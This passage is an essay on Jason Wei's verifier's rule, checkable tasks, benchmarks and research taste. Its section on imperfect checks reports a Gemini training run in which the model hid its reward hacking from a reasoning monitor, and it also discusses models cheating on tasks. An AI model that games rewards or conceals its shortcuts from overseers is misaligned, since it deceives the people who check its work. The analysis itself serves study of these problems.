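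In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of tasks, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts minus the share among all answers. If a model solves 40% of problems, and 70% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 30 points. Gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about science or general knowledge. This makes sense, because someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

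Models in the broader study gained little from checking their own answers, which seems to conflict with the BrowseComp result. The results probably differ because GLM-4.5 could search the web for new evidence while it checked, whereas the models in the broader study could only reason further.

Both papers give multiplying large matrices as a task that is about as hard to check as to do. That is true if you check by redoing the multiplication, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way in the 1970s. His method tests a claim that A × B = C by picking a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and comparing A(B*r*) with C*r*. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so twenty rounds cut the risk of missing an error to about one in a million. Each round takes about *n*² steps for matrices with *n* rows, compared with *n*³ for ordinary multiplication. How verifiable a task is therefore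 depends partly on what checks people have invented.

### Practising on many problems

These experiments involve choosing among a finished model's answers. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) tested training instead. It introduced 400 environments, each a program that generates endless problems of one kind and checks the answers. For integration, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to recover the original function from, so the program never has to integrate anything.

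Training on all 400 environments raised a small model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training instead raised the score by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. In separate experiments, adding more environments also improved performance on kinds of problems the model had never practised. Checkable tasks can therefore teach skills that carry over to other tasks, although the gain here was modest.

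The experiments also depended on problems being the right difficulty, a condition missing from Wei's list. RL learns from differences in reward between attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, a batch of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time, and a batch of eight failures has no differences to learn from. The RLVE system therefore starts with easy problems and moves up a level whenever the model gets 90% right.

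### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes between a problem whose solution can be checked directly and a collection of related problems with known answers. The collection is useful for training, but a famous open problem has no answer key, so a model has to rely on skills it learned elsewhere.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was such a problem until 20 November 2026, when Alpöge (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

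It would be hard to design a check that better meets the criteria of objective truth and low noise. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers written by different programmers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

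The proof meets Wei's speed criterion less well. It is 17 million lines long, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took nearly 28 minutes on 80. Both times are far longer than Wei's "few seconds", but still trivial compared with the effort of finding the proof.

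It fits continuous reward worst, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, which gives a model a graded score on a benchmark. But on a single open problem, the average stays at zero until somebody solves it. Lean can check each intermediate result, or lemma, but not whether a correct lemma will help solve the problem. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right analogy with a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He and Claude each made some of the judgments about direction, without a verifier to check them.

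This suggests that the five properties are not equally important. A result like this one seems to require a reliable check on an agreed question. Speed and graded rewards matter more in training, where a model needs feedback on huge numbers of attempts.

The proof is a clear success for Wei's forecast. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected it around 2035. OpenAI had announced another success in September, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company put its results fully into Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test".

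### Proportional to what?

The word "proportional" in the rule implies a scale, but Wei gives no way to score a task on the five properties or to weigh one property against another. A developer therefore can't use the rule to decide whether a fast, unreliable check is better than a slow, exact one.

His evidence also has a selection problem. He says that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so he has no comparison group of hard-to-check benchmarks on which AI could have failed. Wei's earlier essay *Successful language model evals* contains a counterexample. He writes that models became good at translation and summarization faster than researchers could develop good tests for them. Models could learn these tasks by imitating the many translations and summaries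 people had written, so a verifier isn't the main source of learning for every task.

The second half of the rule is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". For example, a computer can check the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, the kind that protects encrypted web traffic, almost instantly by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on today's machines. A near miss reveals almost nothing, so there is no continuous reward either. If AI never factors such numbers, a defender of the rule can say that the task wasn't possible. Wei's forecast about the "next few years" is better because it sets a deadline and so could turn out to be wrong.

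### When the check misses something

Instagram is a less straightforward example than Wei suggests. A user can check that photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Zeng, He and colleagues give security flaws as a case where code can be easy to write but very hard to verify.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that verification is not generally easier than generation. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, replied that a customer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because they can reject one that is too obscure to judge and ask for another. Christiano accepted that checking is sometimes harder than generating, but doubted that this matters much for the work people want to delegate.

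Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* applies the dispute to everyday products. He expects that if he researched almost any product he owns, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that were worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

Wei can accept much of this, since he lists tasks that are harder to verify than to solve. The argument is a bigger problem for his "low noise" condition. Random errors in a check tend to average out over many attempts, but a systematic gap doesn't, because training rewards the bad answers it lets through. Christiano's customer is also in a weaker position if the supplier keeps learning which proposals get accepted.

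Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program, but one attempt in 1,000 produces an incorrect program that also passes. If a model writes a correct program one time in ten, about 99% of the programs that pass are correct. If it writes a correct program one time in 100,000, about 99% of the programs that pass are incorrect, and RL will reinforce them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The test suite is the same in both cases, so one that has little noise on easy problems can still be very noisy on hard ones.

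Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a real example from Google, which accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

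This was a small run that did not feed into any product, and newer models may be better behaved. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. But the Google result fits the first half of Wei's rule well. Google wanted to reduce hacking, but training reduced only mentions of it, which were easier to detect than the hacking itself.

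### Alignment research

The difference matters for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI progresses fastest where results are easy to check, it may speed up work on capabilities, where test scores are plentiful, more than work on safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that the conceptual side of alignment is especially hard to evaluate, because experiments and formal proofs can't settle many of its questions. A model could produce a persuasive but mistaken argument that some training method is safe, and rewarding it for persuading reviewers would encourage this.

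Wei's advice about preparing checks in advance can help with part of this. For example, researchers can train a hidden flaw into a model and score auditing methods by whether they find it. It is much harder to check whether a method that finds planted flaws also finds natural ones.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes measurable work cheap, people's time for verification will become the bottleneck. They warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. Lu and colleagues' experiments support this warning. The more a verifier's solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Verifiers from a different model family did better.

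### The jagged edge and the speed of takeoff

Wei infers from his rule that AI will have a "jagged edge", performing much better on verifiable tasks than on others. Benchmark results from 2026 fit this pattern. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) compared benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores, a sign that progress has stalled. The best scores were nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks.

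Majumdar's explanation differs from Wei's. He argues that a prompt for creative writing leaves out things that determine what a reader will like, and that some of these have no fixed value. Better verifiers should raise the writing scores if Wei is right, but if Majumdar is right, part of the gap will remain however the models are trained. A score below the maximum may then reflect disagreement among readers more than a lack of skill.

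In posts and a talk at the Stanford AI Club in 2025, Wei also used AI's uneven progress to argue against a fast takeoff, a sudden burst in which AI improves itself. He expected self-improvement to be gradual, probably taking a decade. A model that could train its successor would do it inefficiently at first, and it would not improve in every field at once. One hard case he gave was Tlingit, a Native American language with only a few hundred speakers and therefore very little data. He also thought that progress in science would have to wait for real-world experiments.

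Progress in mathematics has since been faster than forecasters expected, and the loss on OpenAI's internal code has been falling much faster since early 2026. Neither fact shows that AI is improving itself, and progress can be very fast in one field and slow in another. But uneven progress doesn't by itself imply a gradual takeoff. That depends on whether AI research is one of the fast fields, because better AI research could speed up progress in many others.

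By Wei's own criteria, much of AI research is fairly easy to verify. Loss and benchmark scores are objective and can be used to rank models. The difficulty is checking many ideas quickly, since a large training run takes weeks and a company can afford only a few. Small experiments are quicker, but some improvements only show up at scale. Wei's case for a gradual takeoff therefore depends more on how slow and expensive large experiments are than on the difficulty of a language such as Tlingit.

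## Wei's advice on choosing, measuring and presenting research

When large experiments are slow and expensive, it matters a lot which ones people choose to run. In *Practicing AI research*, one of his earliest essays, Wei argues that people learn research through practice, as they learn a sport or an instrument. He divides it into four skills: choosing an idea, designing and running experiments, writing the paper, and maximizing its impact.

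### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Wei likes topics that are simple, general and likely to last, and he thinks most people should spend more time choosing. A narrow topic limits a project's impact, however well the researcher carries out the work. He shares a friend's suggestion to work either on a popular topic, and do it better than everyone else, or on one that might become popular next. The first option is safer but takes very hard work, while the second can bring far greater rewards. Beginners can ask experienced researchers which topics excite them.

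In *Research I enjoy*, he applies this taste to his own papers:

| Paper | Wei's view now | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Fond of it | Works for any task, improves with model size and needs no extra training |
| Scaling instruction tuning (2022) | Fond of it | Should keep improving with more data and better base models |
| Emergent abilities (2022) | Fond of it | Put scattered results into a clear framework |
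| How word frequency affects learning of grammar (2021) | Less fulfilling | Rigorous, but covered one model size and one narrow task, subject-verb agreement |
| A "cognitive regularizer" for language models (2021) | Less fulfilling | Interested few people, and the benefit shrinks with more data |
| Easy data augmentation (2019) | Less fulfilling | Gained a few percent, much of which disappears with more data or pretraining |

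The data augmentation paper, about adding altered copies of training examples, already had more than 1,000 citations when Wei wrote the essay. In a draft question-and-answer document for students, he says it probably got him into Google's AI residency, which he calls the biggest jumpstart to his career. He had borrowed the idea from medical imaging, a field he later gave up, and its popularity surprised him. He didn't plan chain-of-thought prompting either. He got the idea from meditation, first wrote a paper about language models producing a "stream of consciousness", and then tried the approach on math word problems.

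His criteria separate the papers he likes from the ones he regrets, but he applied them after he knew how the papers turned out. A researcher can judge in advance whether an idea is simple, but it is much harder to judge whether it will last, which is the criterion the augmentation paper did not meet.

### Finding an audience

Wei recommends working fast on experiments without sacrificing rigor, and he asks colleagues what he has missed. He also values tedious work. For an early lung cancer project, he spent more than 40 hours labelling images for pathologists to review. The labelling gave him intuitions that he used in three later papers.

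Wei expects most people to skim a paper or see only one figure on Twitter, so he puts most effort into the abstract and introduction and makes figures that can be understood without the text. He uses simple words because many AI researchers are not native English speakers. After publication, he recommends giving talks, writing blog posts and tweets, and sharing code. He calls this the most underrated of the four skills and quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who thought researchers must spend at least half their time on presentation.

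Clear writing and shared code help everyone who uses the work, but promotion mostly shifts attention from one paper to another, because readers have limited time. If every researcher followed Hamming's advice, few would gain an audience and all would have less time for research.

Wei used a spreadsheet to track how well he promoted himself on Twitter, where he went from 378 followers in February 2022 to 23,600 in May 2023. For 83 tweets, he recorded the likes and the followers gained within 24 hours, and he tried to forecast both, with little success. About 12,500 followers arrived within a day of one of these tweets, and 8,100 of those came from his ten best. In the top two, he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that he had become a research scientist at Google. Together they brought in about 4,700 followers, while a meme about prompting got 1,200 likes and 85 followers.

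Wei noticed that he was spending free moments thinking up jokes that would get likes. He concluded that this was a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it, and he stopped tracking. He had earlier made conference acceptances a similar goal, which he blames for some incremental papers in 2021.

### What makes a benchmark succeed

A benchmark can do to a whole field what the spreadsheet did to Wei. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei calls evals, another word for benchmarks, "incentives for the research community", and says a key job of a team leader is to dictate which one to optimize. He counts an eval as successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. Most failures, in his view, come from at least one avoidable mistake:

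| What an eval needs | Wei's example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Enough questions | GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gives different scores with different prompts |
| Correct answers and grading | On Natural Questions, when GPT-4 and the answer key disagreed, the key was more likely to be wrong |
| A single headline number | The first version of HELM had too many metrics and subsets |
| Little work to run | BIG-Bench needed two kinds of infrastructure and took a long time |
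| A task that matters | BIG-Bench Hard, which Wei helped make, included recommending movies and closing parentheses |
| Slow saturation | Models did so well on GLUE and SuperGLUE that researchers could no longer show big gains |

Wei defines an eval's success by its adoption, so an eval could succeed by his definition and still measure the wrong thing. Some of his advice is openly about marketing. For example, he offers to run his evals on other people's models, because people whose models do well will promote the eval.

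Wei's advice to use at least 1,000 examples has a firmer basis. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy, that is 5 points with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 7 points with 100 questions and 2.2 with 1,000. A real gap of 5 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance on the smaller test and just detectable on the larger one. Wei suggests even more questions for multiple-choice tests. Guessing narrows the range of scores on these tests, since a model that picks at random among four options still averages 25%.

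Small tests also saturate sooner. Majumdar describes a saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues devised. It equals exp(−(Δ/SE)²), where Δ is the score gap between leading models and SE is the gap's standard error. If two models score around 90% and are 2 points apart, the index is about 0.80 with 100 questions, which counts as high saturation, and about 0.11 with 1,000, which counts as low.

Size alone won't keep an eval useful for long. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so even new ones often saturate. Wei lists MMLU and MATH among successful evals. But *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported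 no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Developers can omit scores for reasons other than saturation, but the strongest models were already above 90% on MMLU. Researchers work to raise scores on popular evals, which saturates them and makes Wei's last criterion the hardest to meet.

### The benchmarks Wei helped make

At OpenAI, Wei was the first-listed author of SimpleQA (2024) and BrowseComp (2025), and the second on HealthBench (2025).

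| Eval | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 4,326 questions | A model compares each answer with a key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted |
| BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find on the web | 1,266 questions | A model compares a short final answer with a key |
| HealthBench: conversations about health | 5,000 conversations | A model awards points using criteria that physicians wrote |

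All three pass the size test. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.8 points on SimpleQA and 1.4 on BrowseComp.

SimpleQA did less well on the correctness of its own answers. Other researchers later released *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which removed the erroneous and ambiguous questions they had found. Average scores hardly changed, but GPT-4o and two Claude models did significantly worse on the new version and o4-mini did better, so the choice of questions affected comparisons between models. Models with access to tools get nearly everything right on the new version, so the test is useful for measuring what a model remembers but isn't very useful for evaluating an assistant that can search.

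SimpleQA also shows that two models can get the same score while giving very different numbers of wrong answers. Its F1 score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 53 right, while another attempts only 50 and gets 40 right. Both have an F1 score of about 53%, but the first gave 47 wrong answers and the second 10, so a user who can't check the answers would much prefer the second model.

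BrowseComp fits Wei's remark that successful evals are usually associated with a big result. When OpenAI released the test, its deep research system solved about half the questions, while GPT-4o with browsing solved about 2%. Wei had worked on both deep research and BrowseComp.

HealthBench departs furthest from Wei's criteria, but it has a good reason to. He had complained that popular evals still relied on very simple grading although language models give long answers. HealthBench uses a model to grade long answers, so any bias in that model can affect every score. It is also specialized, and Wei had warned that specialized evals reach fewer people. A pathology benchmark he made had gained only 40 citations.

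### Do only the best results count?

In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei argues that what counts in AI research is a person's best work, and he gives "the best five works in your career" as the measure. The argument has three parts:

- Most of a researcher's impact comes from a few seminal works.
- Failed projects cost little.
- Exceptional ability at one thing therefore outweighs incompetence at the rest of the job.

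Wei's own career fits the claim about impact, since chain-of-thought prompting overshadows dozens of his other papers. AI as a whole may not advance this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes most progress as an incremental process in which developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Someone who fixes things reliably could contribute a great deal without writing a seminal paper.

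Low-stakes failure matters because it lets people keep trying. If each project has a 2% chance of becoming a seminal work, a researcher who runs 20 projects a year for five years has an 87% chance of at least one success. But if each project also has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 63%. Most experiments can't do much damage, but releasing a model can, and so can a safety test that misses a dangerous ability. Much of safety work is closer to Wei's example of a job outside his category, a soccer defender, who can lose the whole game with a single mistake.

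In *Dopamine cycles in AI research*, Wei writes that big bets involve hard work and uncertainty, and that failure can leave the researcher feeling helpless.

One strength may be enough if colleagues make up for a researcher's weaknesses. Wei knows a top researcher who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview, but such a person needs colleagues who can code. His earlier advice in *Practicing AI research* suggests that one strength may not be enough. He warns that messy execution can ruin brilliant ideas and that the writing can massively change how people receive a paper. If so, the four skills are more like numbers multiplied together, where one value near zero makes the whole product small.

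The examples are also a biased sample, because Wei draws them from people who succeeded. Many researchers with one great talent and the same weaknesses may have failed without anyone writing about them. He partly concedes this when he warns against copying role models. An admirer can't tell which traits helped, and a famous researcher may get away with a bold, unsupported claim that would hurt someone less established. The warning applies to his own earlier method of listing researchers he admired and looking for what they had in common.

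### Learning from one's own attempts

In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei applies his case for "on-policy" training to people. He treats school as the imitation stage and argues that afterwards people do better by playing to their own strengths than by copying someone else's. A colleague might be better at "yolo runs", ambitious experiments with many untested choices, because they built the codebase. Wei's own strengths are reading data and running ablations, which test what each part of a system contributes. He once spent a month ablating decisions he had made by instinct while working on deep research, and says it taught him what type of RL works well.

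The analogy is weakest on feedback. Unlike a model in training, a researcher gets perhaps a few dozen attempts a year, at problems that keep changing, and may wait years to find out whether an idea mattered. If seminal work appears only every few years, as Wei says, a career provides only a handful of large rewards to learn from. In an advertisement for a safety research job, OpenAI asks for good research taste "in domains with weak feedback loops", where this kind of learning works worst.

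People can also learn from mistakes they didn't make themselves. In the draft for students, Wei calls learning from feedback a "criminally underrated" skill and says he used to ask his advisor every week what he could do better. This is good advice, but it relies more on other people's experience than the on-policy lesson suggests.

### Safety research and long hours

In the same draft, Wei recommends alignment as a research direction. He expects it to be very important, and says people who enter a young field early can have an outsized impact. He lists the lack of great benchmarks and agreed goals among the reasons more people don't work on it, but doesn't think these should stop anyone. He also co-authored the safety paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering.

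Wei also says that stress in AI research is "usually self-imposed". He worked very hard as a Google resident, including a few weeks with more than 40 hours of concentrated coding, partly because he needed to earn a permanent job. Other people in the industry describe pressure from their employers. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* reports crisis meetings, weekend shifts and involuntary transfers to AI teams. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, warns that working from 9am to 9pm six days a week tends to cause burnout. Both articles suggest that Wei's experience is not typical of everyone who works on AI.

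### Can AI learn research taste?

In 2025, Wei wrote a short post titled "Binary-choice questions for AI research taste". Researchers have since tested models this way, showing them two papers or proposals and asking which is better.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and used RL to train models to judge which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model was about as accurate on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. They then used this judge to train another model to propose ideas, which were rated higher than those from the untrained version.

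Training a judge on citations fits verifier's rule because citations are plentiful and easy to count. But Wei calls citations alone "a bit shallow" as a goal. For example, such a judge would probably rate his data augmentation paper highly, even though the paper doesn't match his current taste in research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead asked safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements and score again. The researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments they felt strongly about. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals with clear differences in score. Researchers agree with its labels about 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, does so 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way,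 so the model's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Wei's advice about 1,000 examples is meant to prevent this problem, though reliable expert labels are much harder to collect than citation counts.

Choosing between two ideas is also easier than having a good one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026, using the similarity of those papers to each other as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The models often found the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

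A proposal that matches no published paper could still be ahead of its time, which is the aim of Wei's riskier strategy. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. Those that shared no ideas with human papers received the lowest ratings, but the models included inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better.

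Developers still leave most of these choices to people. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now" and has tested one part of it, choosing the next step in a research session. It asked its models for a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Asking a model may therefore help a researcher who is off course,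 but it could mislead one who is on the right track, and it is often hard to know which is the case.
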